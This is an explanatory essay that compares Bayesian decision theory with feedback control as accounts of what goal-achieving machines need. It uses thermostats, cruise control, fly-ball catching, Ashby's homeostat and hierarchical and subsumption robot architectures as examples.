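# Do effective machines need Bayesian beliefs and utilities, or is feedback enough?

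## The question and what it asks

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to keep a system in a desired state despite outside disturbances. Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of reasoning and choice under uncertainty, using probabilities for what may be true and utilities for how good each outcome would be. Both can guide the design of machines that achieve goals, but they give quite different accounts of what such a machine needs inside it.

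Richard Kennaway set the two against each other in 2009, in a post on LessWrong, a forum about human rationality. He had come to the subject from control theory, and he found people presenting Bayesian reasoning as the essence of all successful action. Against this he put the room thermostat, which keeps the temperature in a narrow band with no forecast, no learning and no sensor for the weather. Control systems succeed, he wrote, "while being entirely arational", meaning that they do no reasoning at all, good or bad. He challenged his readers to explain this success in Bayesian terms or to explain why no such explanation exists. One of his closing questions went further: "Does Bayescraft necessarily have anything to do with the task of building a machine" of a kind that the forum was then avoiding as a topic, namely artificial general intelligence? ("Bayescraft" was the forum's slang for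 skill in Bayesian reasoning.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had argued a year earlier in *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008) that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing something at least vaguely Bayesian. Suppose a mind starts with no information about some part of its surroundings and later has ten bits of it, enough to single out one possibility from 1,024 equally likely ones. In between, it must have met evidence and processed at least some of it in the direction that Bayes' theorem prescribes. Otherwise it would have got information from nothing, which Yudkowsky takes the second law of thermodynamics to forbid. His argument is about true beliefs, so it conflicts with Kennaway's example, which is about success, only if success depends on having true beliefs.

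### The Bayesian agent

Take a room on a sunny morning. The wanted temperature is 20 °C and the reading is 19.5. If the window is shut, the sun alone will soon bring the room up to 20. If somebody has left it open, the room will get colder unless the heater comes on. A Bayesian agent in charge of the heater holds a probability for each of these possibilities and revises it by means of Bayes' theorem:

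P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis (the window is open) and E is evidence. P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(H | E), the posterior, is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

Suppose the prior probability that the window is open is 0.2, and the agent then observes that the reading has fallen by half a degree in ten minutes. Such a fall has a probability of 0.6 with the window open and 0.1 with it shut. Its overall probability is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20, so the posterior probability that the window is open is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. The agent's belief state, its probability distribution over the possible states of the world, is now 0.6 for open and 0.4 for shut.

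Michael Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), points out that Bayes' theorem relates only probabilities that an agent holds at one time. A separate rule, conditionalization, requires an agent that learns E to adopt its old P(H | E) as its new probability for H. An agent could satisfy the theorem at every moment and still break that rule.

To act, the agent also needs a utility function, a number for each outcome:

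| | Window open | Window shut |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 8 | 2 |
| Heater off | 0 | 10 |

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Turning the heater on gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, and leaving it off gets 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.0, so the agent turns it on. At the prior of 0.2, the expected utilities would have been 3.2 and 8.0, and the agent would have left the heater off. With these utilities, the two actions have equal expected utility when the probability of an open window is one half.

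Real problems are seldom this small. P(E) is a sum over every hypothesis, and Rescorla notes that computing it may take more time and memory than any physical machine has. Statisticians therefore approximate the posterior probabilities, so a working machine called "Bayesian" is often only approximately Bayesian. One popular method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, draws a long series of random samples, and the chance of drawing a given outcome gets closer to its posterior probability as the series continues.

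### The feedback controller

An ordinary thermostat in the same room has a temperature sensor and a set point, which is the temperature someone has chosen on the dial. The difference between the sensor's reading and the set point is the error. When the reading is below the set point, the thermostat switches the heater on. The room warms, the error shrinks, and eventually the thermostat switches the heater off. Engineers call this a loop because the thermostat's action changes the temperature that its sensor measures.

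Kennaway defines a control system as a device that keeps a variable at a specified value regardless of disturbing forces that would otherwise change it. Its output depends only on the reading and the set point, and possibly on their history. For a thermostat, an open window is such a disturbance. The thermostat has no window sensor, but the cold air lowers the reading, and the switch responds only to the reading. Human balance works partly in the same way. According to the University of Waterloo's *Control Theory* page, most people can stand on one foot, but they quickly start to wobble when they close their eyes because they lose the visual part of the feedback.

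Many controllers do more than switch on and off. A PID controller computes its output as a weighted sum of the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Kennaway says that most installed control systems are PID controllers that somebody tuned by hand. One reader of his post, who had studied control theory in graduate school, objected that engineers use Bayesian inference extensively in the form of the Kalman filter, which estimates a system's state from observations and knowledge of its dynamics. Kennaway had already granted in the post that engineers can design controllers with Bayesian methods, but he argued that they usually don't need to and that doing so takes a lot more mathematics and computing power.

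### Three meanings of "necessary"

The claim that effective action requires Bayesian reasoning may mean that the machine must contain beliefs and utilities as parts. It may mean only that the machine must behave exactly or approximately like a Bayesian agent. Or it may mean that the designer must use Bayesian reasoning to build a machine that works. Whether the claim is true of the thermostat depends on which of these is meant.

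The claim about parts fails. A thermostat has a temperature-sensitive element, a switch and a dial, none of which represents a probability. The dial does specify a goal, but a set point is much less than a utility function. It specifies the desired temperature, but not how much worse 17 degrees is than 18, or how much fuel an extra degree is worth. A defender of the claim can answer that the task is too easy to count. That may well be so, but the claim is then that these parts are necessary for hard tasks, not for effective action in general, and this needs its own argument.

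Whether the claim about behaviour holds depends on the case. On the morning when the reading has just fallen to 19.5, the thermostat and the Bayesian agent both turn the heater on. If the reading has instead stood at 19.5 for ten minutes, the thermostat still heats, because 19.5 is below 20, but the Bayesian agent leaves the heater off and waits for the sun. The agent takes the steady reading as evidence that the window is shut. Its probability of an open window drops to 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.1, so heating has an expected utility of 2.6, against 9.0 for leaving the heater off.

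However, changing one entry in the table removes the difference. If leaving the heater off with the window shut is worth 1 instead of 10, heating is the better action whether the window is open or shut. The agent's belief then doesn't affect what it does, and the two machines act alike in this room. The match therefore depends on the utilities and the surroundings, and someone who picks the utilities after watching the machine can make almost anything match. Testing the claim requires fixing the prior and the utilities beforehand.

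The designer still had to arrange for the heater to come on when the room is cold. With the switch reversed, the same components would heat a hot room and leave a cold one unheated. The designer also had to choose a heater strong enough for the room. Both choices required knowledge that came from evidence. Kennaway says he has not yet dealt with whether the designer "supplied the rationality" that is the real source of the device's power.

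An engineer who tunes a controller by hand tries a setting, watches what happens and adjusts it, without writing down a prior or computing a posterior. In Yudkowsky's broad sense she is still doing something Bayesian, because she moves in the right direction on the evidence. He also allows for Bayesian structure that shows only in the context of surrounding processes, which lets him count the engineer along with the device. This allowance makes his claim very hard to refute, and the claim gives an engineer little guidance because it fits both careful calculation and trial and error. Yudkowsky more or less concedes this when he writes that knowing that a form of cognition is Bayesian isn't very helpful if you don't know how it is Bayesian.

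### What a machine holds and how it learns

The claim about parts was easy to settle for a thermostat because one can open the case and look. In other machines it is less clear what would count as finding a belief.

An explicit representation is a separate part of a machine that stands for a belief, a goal or a model and that the rest of the machine reads. The Bayesian agent's stored 0.6 and the position of the thermostat's dial are both examples. A machine can represent a whole distribution explicitly without listing every probability in it. Temperature takes infinitely many values, and Rescorla observes that no finite device can list a probability for every interval, but a machine can store a bell curve as two numbers, the mean and the variance. With a mean of 20 and a variance of 0.25, the probability of a temperature between 19.5 and 20.5 is about 68 per cent, though the machine doesn't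 store that figure. Rescorla calls this implicit encoding, but the two stored numbers are still explicit in the sense defined above, because the rest of the machine reads them.

An implicit model, by contrast, would be information about the world that someone can recover from the machine's behaviour or structure even though no separate part holds it. An engineer could work out from the thermostat's wiring that the heater warms the room, but whether this makes the wiring a model is disputed. Kennaway says of such devices, "They model nothing, they predict nothing, they learn nothing." Software can be harder to judge. *Clarifying the agent like structure problem*, a LessWrong discussion, describes an algorithm that acts on its data without ever storing a world model of its overall beliefs in memory. The writer suspects that one could entangle the modelling and planning further, until it became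 very difficult to say objectively whether the algorithm forms a model. The writer would also like to see a proof that the most efficient version must keep the two separate, which would give engineers a reason to expect explicit models in efficient machines.

An as-if interpretation describes a system as having beliefs and goals because the description fits its behaviour, without claiming anything about the mechanism. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* compares two accounts of a thermostat. In the plain account, a metal coil moves with the temperature and switches on a heater when it passes a set point. In the other, which comes from the theory of active inference, the thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. The essay recommends the plain account because it is easier. That seems right for a thermostat, since an engineer who knows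 how the coil and heater work learns nothing more about what the device will do from the talk of prediction.

The remaining distinction is between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions and uses the rewards it receives to improve its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. A model-based machine learns or is given a way to predict what each action will lead to, and uses those predictions to choose. A model-free machine learns what to do from the rewards and has no part designed to learn how the environment works.

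Suppose a model-free learner runs the heater for many mornings, tries both actions, gets the numbers in the table as rewards, and records the average reward for each action after a falling reading and after a steady one. If windows and readings follow the Bayesian agent's probabilities, the averages after a falling reading settle near 5.6 for heating and 4.0 for not heating, and after a steady reading near 2.6 for heating and 9.0 for not heating. These are the Bayesian agent's expected utilities, so the learner ends up making the same choices without representing a probability that the window is open.

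Then the landlord repairs the latch, and the prior for an open window drops from 0.2 to 0.05. Someone can update the Bayesian agent by changing that one number. After a fall in the reading, its posterior is now only 0.24, so it leaves the heater off that same morning. The model-free learner keeps heating until enough new mornings have lowered its averages. However, "model-free" describes only how a machine learns. A record of four averages cannot hold a model of the house, but a large neural network that learns the same way might form one that nobody designed.

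### The points in dispute

Much depends on how a feedback loop cancels disturbances it doesn't sense, and on whether loops alone can combine to produce behaviour as complex as walking over rough ground. The theorems offered for the Bayesian side are meant to show that anyone who acts otherwise accepts avoidable losses or breaks a requirement of rationality. The two sides may be closer than they look in cases where a simple controller is the solution to a Bayesian problem.

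They disagree most directly about models. Conant and Ashby (1970) presented a theorem that any regulator that is both maximally successful and maximally simple must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two correspond in structure. The paper concluded that making a model is necessary, which is hard to reconcile with Kennaway's description of the thermostat. A related argument starts from competence at many goals instead of success at one. The matter is partly empirical for trained networks, since researchers can look inside them for beliefs, goals and models.

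Feedback and Bayesian reasoning fail under different conditions, so an engineer has to know which conditions a machine will meet. The choice of design also affects the people who live with the machine. Setting a thermostat to 20 is very different from writing down a utility for every outcome, and a machine's beliefs and goals are easier to check when some part of the machine represents them.

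## The case for feedback

Readers of Kennaway's first post kept telling him that a thermostat must contain at least an implicit model of the room. In a follow-up, he called this the mistake that almost everyone makes on first meeting control systems. People assume that keeping a variable at a target value requires a model of the process, a way to measure or forecast disturbances, and a prediction of what each action will do. He claimed that a controller can work without any of these, not that they are useless. Engineers do build controllers that contain models and make predictions, and he left whether parts of the human body do the same as a question for experiment.

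His other main example was a car's cruise control, which senses the car's speed and moves the accelerator. It has no sensor for the gradient of the road or the headwind, and nothing in it changes when passengers get in. The designer had to know how the engine responds to the pedal to choose the settings, but Kennaway says the finished device contains no representation of that response. It applies a rule to the difference between the set speed and the actual speed, and it keeps applying that rule even when the rule isn't working, such as when a steep downhill stretch pushes the car past the set speed.

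The thermostat has the same limitation. If it switches the heating on at 20 °C and off at 21 °C, and a candle beside it keeps it 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room, the room will stay between 15 and 16 °C on a cold day. The thermostat controls its own reading and cannot detect that the reading no longer matches the room.

### A cruise control in numbers

Kennaway set his readers a small exercise that shows why such a simple rule works. Let p be the car's speed, r the set speed and o the controller's output, here the throttle beyond what the car needs on a level road. The controller and its environment follow two equations:

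o = c(r − p)

dp/dt = k·o + d

The constant c, the gain, is the amount of throttle that the controller adds for each mile per hour of error. The constant k is the acceleration that each unit of throttle produces. The disturbance d is the acceleration due to everything else, such as a hill. If the set speed is fixed and e = r − p is the error, the two equations combine into one:

de/dt = −kc·e − d

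On a level road d is zero, so the error decays exponentially at the rate kc, following e(t) = e(0)·exp(−kct). If each per cent of throttle adds 0.1 mph per second and the gain is 5 per cent of throttle per mph, kc is 0.5 per second. A car doing 46 mph with the control set to 50 starts with an error of 4 mph, which falls to about 1.5 mph after two seconds, 0.5 after four and 0.03 after ten.

The car, travelling at 50 mph, reaches a hill with a gradient of a little under 5 per cent, which slows it by 1 mph every second (d = −1). With no change in throttle, it would lose 10 mph in ten seconds. With the controller, it slows only until the extra throttle balances the hill. Setting de/dt to zero gives an error of −d/(kc), or 2 mph, so the car settles at r + d/(kc) = 48 mph. At that speed, the controller adds 10 per cent of throttle, which offsets the 1 mph per second lost to the hill.

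The controller can't eliminate this offset, because its output is zero whenever the error is zero. Doubling the gain would halve the offset to 1 mph, but a designer can't keep doubling the gain. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that very large gains amplify measurement noise. They also cause trouble when the system responds with a delay.

Adding up the error over time removes the offset altogether:

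o = c(r − p) + b∫(r − p)dt

The speed can settle only when the integral stops changing, which happens only when the error is zero. With b at 0.625 per cent of throttle for each mph of error per second, the error t seconds after the start of the hill is t·exp(−t/4) mph. The speed falls to about 48.5 mph after four seconds, then recovers to 49.2 after ten and 49.9 after twenty. Eventually the integral term supplies the whole 10 per cent of throttle. An engineer could work out the hill's gradient from that number, although people disagree about whether this makes the number a model of the hill. At the top of the hill the stored 10 per cent is too much, and the car speeds up to about 51.5 mph before the integral runs down.

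These are the P and I terms of a PID controller. The D term responds to how fast the error is changing, and it matters most when the controller has to bring a moving mass to rest at a chosen point. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* illustrates this with a controller that sets a mass's acceleration to control its position. The P term alone pulls the mass towards the target like a spring, so the mass overshoots and, without friction, swings back and forth forever. The D term opposes the motion, as a shock absorber does, and lets the mass come to rest. It is the closest a PID controller gets to a forecast, since the rate of change indicates where the error is heading, but the controller computes it entirely from readings it already has.

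### How much of industry uses PID

Kennaway said that most installed control systems are PID controllers tuned by hand. *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (2026) supports both points. It cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in which 97 per cent of the regulatory loops used PID, and it reports that engineers still tune most of them by changing the set point, looking at the response and adjusting a gain by judgement.

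However, the 97 per cent figure is old. *PID Tuning via Desired Step Response Curve Fitting* (2025) dates it to a 2002 American survey, and mentions a 1989 Japanese study that found PID in over 90 per cent of control loops. The 97 per cent figure also applies only to regulatory loops, which hold a variable at a set point, the job that PID does best. More recent evidence for the process industry is less exact. In *Towards Standardising PID Controllers in the Process Industry*, Bauer, Sundström and colleagues (2026) write that engineers usually use the standard PID block hundreds if not thousands of times.

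PID doesn't suit every machine. *Beyond the Control Equations* (Chur, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 184 controllers in open-source robot software, describes PID as needing no model of the system and as suited to systems with one input and one output. It describes model predictive control, which uses a model to solve an optimisation problem while the machine is running, as particularly suitable for systems with many inputs and outputs.

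Even in a chemical plant, engineers sometimes measure the disturbances. The basic PID block that Bauer and colleagues describe has a feedforward input, which an engineer can use to pass on a measured disturbance before it has moved the controlled variable. This is consistent with Kennaway's claim, which was only about what control requires. But it means that PID's success in industry is not always due to feedback alone.

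### Cancelling a disturbance that nobody sees

On the hill, the throttle came to match a gradient that nothing in the car measured. Kennaway described a computer task in which a person does the same thing. A mark drifts left and right across the screen, and the person moves a mouse to keep it lined up with a fixed mark. The moving mark's position is the mouse position plus a random disturbance, which the program calculates but never displays. Kennaway says the correlation between the mouse and the disturbance is typically around −0.99, and he scored −0.987 when he tried it for the post. The correlation between the mouse and the moving mark, which the person can see, is close to zero.

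These results were informal, but Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, obtained the same pattern from a simulation. His controller had only an integral term, and, as in the mouse task, the controlled variable was the sum of the controller's output and a smoothly varying random disturbance. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance and 0.002 with the controlled variable. The disturbance was typically 23 times as large as the remaining error.

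The strong correlation arises because successful control keeps the output plus the disturbance near zero, so the output must be close to the disturbance with its sign reversed. The weak one arises because the controller integrates the error, which makes the output's rate of change proportional to the error. Kennaway proves that a smooth quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change in the long run. Roughly, it passes through each value as often on the way up as on the way down.

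Kennaway's first post is too broad in writing as if the weak correlation between input and output held for control tasks in general. In the cruise control with only a proportional term, the throttle is a fixed multiple of the error, so at a constant set speed its correlation with the car's speed is exactly −1. A psychologist who measured that device's input and output would find the connection at once.

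Researchers have run similar tasks with human subjects. In *Slower Visuomotor Corrections with Unchanged Latency are Consistent with Optimal Adaptation*, elderly subjects controlled a cursor whose velocity was set by their hand input and a random perturbation. This is the same environment as the car on the hill, with k equal to 1. The subjects could not cancel the perturbation perfectly because they could not foresee it and their responses were delayed and noisy. *Intention tremor and deficits of sensory feedback control in multiple sclerosis* models the subject with PID-type feedback gains, but the model also uses internal estimates of the arm's dynamics to predict the effect of a movement.

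Fitting a model with a predictor to people's movements shows that the −0.99 correlation is weak evidence about the mechanism, though the fit doesn't prove that their brains contain a predictor. Anything that kept the mark in place, with or without predictions, would produce that correlation. The task does establish that a person can cancel a disturbance without sensing it separately.

### Catching a fly ball

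Kennaway gave another example, a fielder in baseball or cricket. The fielder can run so that the direction to the ball stays constant, because a ball that stays in the same direction while it gets closer is coming straight at the fielder. The fielder could instead estimate the ball's trajectory and run to where it should land, but Kennaway thought this would not be very effective, because nobody can estimate the trajectory well enough.

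Researchers have mostly studied a slightly different rule, since a ball struck at about eye level has to rise in the fielder's view before it can come down. The rule concerns the tangent of the elevation angle, which is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. In the Chapman strategy, as *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* sets it out, the fielder runs so that this number rises at a steady rate. The table shows why the rule works. It gives the tangent for a fielder who stands still while a ball approaches from 40 metres away, with a flight of 3.5 seconds and no air resistance:

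| Where the ball comes down | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m in front of the fielder | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| At the fielder | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| 3 m behind the fielder | 0.44 | 0.95 | 2.34 |

If the rise is slowing down, the ball will land in front and the fielder should run forwards. If it is speeding up, the ball will go overhead and the fielder should run back. For balls hit to one side, *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* gives a companion rule, which is to run so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line. Neither rule involves working out where the ball will land. Several studies cited in *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* found that catchers do adjust their running speed to keep the tangent rising steadily.

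*Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes a rival view, in which good fielders look at the ball early, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. Fielders also have to judge whether they can reach the ball, which the Chapman strategy doesn't cover. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) concluded in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people do not base this judgement on the acceleration of the ball's image.

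The running paths themselves are hard to use as evidence, because a fielder who predicts well may take nearly the same path as one who follows the rule. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, separated the two by changing gravity in virtual reality. In their predictive model, the fielder estimates the remaining flight time from the start of the flight:

T = 2sγ̇ / (gθ)

Here s is the ball's real diameter, θ is the angle it spans in the fielder's view, γ̇ is the rate at which its elevation angle is rising, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The model uses T to estimate where the ball will land, and keeps revising T and the landing point as the fielder runs. A fielder who relies on this model needs a value for gravity, which the Chapman strategy doesn't require. So if people predict, a wrong assumption about gravity should affect the paths they run.

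Twelve volunteers chased virtual balls under normal gravity and under gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker, and the researchers analysed the data from eleven of them. The predictive model reproduced the effect of gravity on the paths. A controller based on the angles alone could not, even with extra adjustable parameters. The predictive model fitted the paths best when it used a weighted average of Earth's gravity and the simulated gravity, with about 19 per cent of the weight on Earth's.

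This is good evidence that people use some knowledge of gravity, but it comes from a small group in an artificial setting. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight and participants never learned whether they had caught it, which may have encouraged them to predict. The predictive model also fitted only modestly better overall, explaining 98 per cent of the variation in sideways velocity against 94 per cent for the other model. Aguado and López-Moliner add that the two models' paths are almost indistinguishable under normal gravity, so the older findings of a steadily rising tangent cannot rule out prediction.

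Kennaway therefore seems right that catching a ball doesn't require prediction, but too quick to dismiss prediction as ineffective. The successful predictor in this experiment is still a feedback system, because it keeps updating its estimate of the landing place as it watches the ball.

### The designer's reasoning

The main reply to Kennaway was that somebody had already done the reasoning. Suppose a person works out some simple rules from a detailed model of the world, and someone else follows them blindly and succeeds. One reader argued that this success still comes from reasoning, and that a thermostat is like the person following the rules. Rational people also rely on their own earlier reasoning. In a familiar situation, they repeat what worked last time without recalculating, and we don't call them irrational for it.

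Kennaway agreed that the designer has a model and that the device exists because of somebody's reasoning, but he replied that the device doesn't work by means of that reasoning. To find out how it works, one has to examine it, and inventors have sometimes been wrong about how their own inventions work. He said the same of evolution. Mammals may have a steady body temperature because it helped them reproduce, but that doesn't explain the mechanism that keeps it steady.

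The same reader then restated the objection without using the word "arational". Many possible controllers would not work, the reader argued, and the ones we come across tend to work because some process, perhaps a designer's thinking or natural selection, used evidence to fit them to their surroundings. Kennaway did not dispute this, and a third participant concluded that the two disagreed only about how to use a word.

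The two explanations are compatible, because the mechanism explains why the car holds 50 mph on this hill and the history explains why the manufacturer fitted a device that keeps its speed steady.

An identical cruise control assembled by accident would hold 50 mph just as well, so the device's history isn't part of how it works. But nobody would expect such an accident, and Kennaway's account of the mechanism doesn't explain why working cruise controls are common.

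The equations also show how much the designer has to supply. If the gain has the wrong sign, the error grows, and at the rate used above an error of 1 mph becomes 12 mph in five seconds. With the right sign, any gain makes the error decay on a level road. The designer therefore has to supply the right sign and a gain large enough for the hills but small enough for the noise and delay. This is far less than a model of the car, the road and the weather, and an engineer can find both by trial and error.

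It is harder to separate a controller from the process that tuned it when the controller is also the learner. A reader who helped to teach sailing pointed out that beginners either steer too timidly or turn too far and then overcorrect, and that they improve by seeing how the boat reacts. Kennaway can still distinguish the steering from the practice that tuned it, but the same person does both, so an account of the steering alone only partly explains how that person manages to stay on course.

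If "necessary" means that the machine must contain beliefs and utilities, Kennaway is right that they are unnecessary, since the cruise control holds its speed without either. His critics are right that evidence has to shape the design, but that doesn't mean the designer must use Bayesian reasoning. Natural selection also shapes controllers, and it has no beliefs to update. Neither side shows whether a good controller must at least behave like a Bayesian agent, though for some problems a PID controller's output is exactly what such an agent would choose.

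## From simple loops to complex behaviour

A cruise control controls one variable, and its designer has already given its gain the right sign. A machine that walks over rough ground has dozens of variables, and correcting one disturbs the others. Its designer may not know in advance how to connect them all. Researchers have still produced a good deal of complex behaviour with feedback, although the most capable of these machines no longer closely resemble a thermostat.

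### A machine that changes its own wiring

In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could correct feedback of the wrong sign by itself. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes its four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet turns from its centre, the more current its unit sends to the other three, which turns their magnets. Each connection has a direction and a strength. With some settings the magnets return to the centre after a push, but with others a small push grows until they swing far from it.

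When a magnet is about 45 degrees off centre, a relay closes and a stepping switch moves to its next position, which changes the connections. The switch keeps stepping, once every two or three seconds, until the magnet comes back. Ashby took the values for the positions from a table of random numbers. There are four switches with 25 positions each, so the machine has 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations to try. In one trial with a single unit, the operator reversed a connection by hand, and the first new position made the unit stable again. After a second reversal, the unit went through three unstable positions before the fourth one worked.

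Ashby called such a system ultrastable. His later definition, reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, has two feedback loops. A fast one runs between the machine and its surroundings, and a much slower one changes the machine's settings, but only when some variable goes outside its limits. His example was an aeroplane whose ailerons, the flaps that make it roll, are connected backwards. An ordinary autopilot would respond to a small roll by increasing it, and would keep doing so. A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but a large enough roll would trigger its switches, which would keep changing its settings until it levelled the plane.

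The designer of a homeostat therefore doesn't need to know the right sign, but he does need to choose the limits and provide a range of settings that includes some good ones. Ashby also tested the machine with a complication he had not thought of when he built it, a glass fibre that forced two of the magnets to move together. The fibre made the machine unstable, and the switches changed the settings until it was stable again. When the operator removed the fibre, the machine became unstable once more, because its new settings depended on a constraint that no part of the machine represented.

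Ashby explained why a bigger homeostat wouldn't achieve much more. Suppose that a random setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and that the machine needs a single setting that is stable in all of them. With N environments, the chance is one in 10ᴺ. If the search takes a second on average for one environment, it takes about a minute and a half for three and 3.2 billion centuries for twenty. The machine also doesn't store old solutions, so after adapting to one environment and then another, it usually has to start from scratch on returning to the first. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle put a simulated homeostat in control of a simulated robot and found that the time taken increased with the number of units.

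Ashby blamed the problem largely on his assumption that every part of the machine affects every other part. On the same figures, twenty separate parts adapting one after another would need about twenty seconds, if each had to cope with one environment and kept its settings. Scaling up feedback therefore depends partly on arranging loops so that each handles a small problem.

### Loops that set the targets of other loops

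William Powers founded perceptual control theory, which treats behaviour as the control of what an organism perceives. He proposed a hierarchy of feedback loops in which only the lowest loops drive the muscles or motors. Each higher loop acts by changing the set points of the loops below it.

*Control of a multi-legged robot based on hierarchical PCT* (Kennaway, 1999) applies the idea to a simulated six-legged robot. Each leg has three joint movements, so there are 18 controllers at the bottom level. Each senses how fast its joint is turning, compares this with a set point and applies a torque. Above them, six more controllers regulate the body's height, forward position, sideways position, heading, pitch and roll. A fixed table of ones, zeros and minus ones converts their outputs into set points for the joint controllers. All 24 are PID controllers, with the integral term off by default.

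If the body is 2 cm too low and the height controller's gain is 5 degrees per second for each centimetre, the height controller sets every elbow to open at 10 degrees per second and every shoulder to swing downwards at the same rate. The joint controllers apply torque to bring the joints to those speeds. The set points drop to 5 degrees per second when the body is 1 cm too low, and to zero when it is at the right height. No part of the robot works out which joint angles would produce the right height.

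Several controllers act on most joints at once. The front elbows, for example, respond to the controllers for height, sideways position, heading, pitch and roll. Correcting the pitch may therefore disturb the height, but the height controller corrects this as it would any other disturbance. When Kennaway applied a simulated force to the body, the body stayed where it was and the forces in the legs rose to match. Under a downward force, the robot dropped to the ground when he switched off the height controller and got up when he switched it on again. It also kept control of its body with some legs disabled, as long as it had enough left to balance on.

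To make the robot walk, Kennaway wrote a fixed sequence of movements. The robot lifts a pair of legs, swings them forwards and puts them down, which moves the centre of the footprint forwards. The body is then too far back relative to the feet, so the position controller swings all the legs backwards, which moves the body forwards. Two further controllers sense the direction and distance of a landmark and choose between walking, turning and stopping. When the landmark was on the far side of a short staircase, the robot climbed up and down the stairs to reach it, although it had no sensor for stairs and no plan for climbing them.

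A later six-legged version had 44 proportional controllers and looked for food on hilly ground. It had no information about the ground ahead, and the only model Kennaway acknowledged in it was of its own geometry, which it used to calculate where its feet were. Yet he noticed that people who watched it go round the side of a hill assumed it had planned the route.

In the 1999 simulation, the legs had no mass and moved into position instantly, which removes much of what makes walking hard. Kennaway wrote that only a physical robot could settle whether the method works, and two robots now provide some evidence. *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm* (Matić, Valerjev and Gomez-Marin, 2021) describes an arm with four degrees of freedom, built on Powers's plan. The arm reproduced several features of human movement, such as a bell-shaped speed curve during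 a straight reach. *Achieving natural behavior in a robot using neurally inspired hierarchical perceptual control* (Barter and Yin, 2021) reports that a robot of this type kept its posture and walked despite unpredictable disturbances, without training and without calculating joint positions.

These results are good evidence that feedback can coordinate a body, but they show less about how a machine could decide what to do with it. In Kennaway's robot, the highest set points came from a user dragging a slider or from a rule about a landmark. A hierarchy of this kind always needs something to set its top-level targets.

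### Layers of reflexes

According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), most roboticists in the early 1980s thought a mobile robot needed a sensing system to turn raw data into a model of the world, a planning system and an execution system. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected this division. His paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) argued that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. If somebody moves a chair, a robot's stored map becomes wrong, but the robot can still detect the chair in its new place if it uses its sensors often enough.

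Brooks had precedents in the "tortoises" that Grey Walter built in the 1940s, which steered towards light and backed away from obstacles. *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* describes how they also went to a lit hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low, and how a simple analogue circuit controlled all of this behaviour. Brooks turned this style of design into a general method, the subsumption architecture. The designer starts with a layer that produces a complete behaviour, gets it working in a real robot, and then adds more layers on top. A higher layer can block a signal in a lower one and replace it with its own.

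His first robot, Allen, had three layers. The lowest kept it away from obstacles. This layer treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and moved the robot in the direction of the sum of the forces. With one obstacle 1 metre to the left and another 2 metres ahead, the forces are 1 and ¼, so Allen would move to the right and slightly backwards. A separate reflex stopped it if something was directly in front of it as it moved forwards.

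The next layer made Allen wander by generating a new random heading about every ten seconds. It added this heading to the repulsive forces, and the sum replaced the lower layer's direction. If the random heading is straight ahead with a strength of 1, the sum is 1 − ¼ = ¾ forward and 1 to the right, so the robot sets off about 53 degrees to the right of straight ahead. The stopping reflex still worked as before.

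The top layer looked for distant places and tried to head towards them. Its chosen heading replaced the random one, but the repulsive forces still applied, so the robot often strayed from that heading. The layer therefore measured how far the robot had travelled and sent corrections. It was in effect another feedback loop, with the lower layers as part of what it had to control. Kennaway considers subsumption the only approach similar to Powers's, but points out that it has no general rule for connecting the layers, whereas in Powers's scheme a higher loop can act only by changing the set points of the loops below it.

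Brooks's two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, avoided obstacles, wandered and chased moving objects with a program that fitted on a single chip of only 256 logic gates. One layer of the program drove the car towards its target and another stopped it from hitting things, so the cars followed their targets at a short distance even though no layer contained that goal.

### Problems that sensing does not solve

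Suppose somebody tells Allen that the door at the end of the corridor locks at six. At half past five, its sonar detects nothing unusual, and sensing more often wouldn't help. To leave in time, the robot would have to store a fact about a place it can't sense and a time that hasn't come.

David Kirsh made this kind of objection in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), his reply to Brooks. He accepted that a creature can get by without concepts as long as its immediate surroundings indicate what to do next. But people also take precautions, anticipate what others will do, follow advice and think problems through before they act. In his lecture notes *Brooks* (2003), Rapaport summarises the objection as the claim that memory, reasoning and learning by being told all require concepts, and therefore representations.

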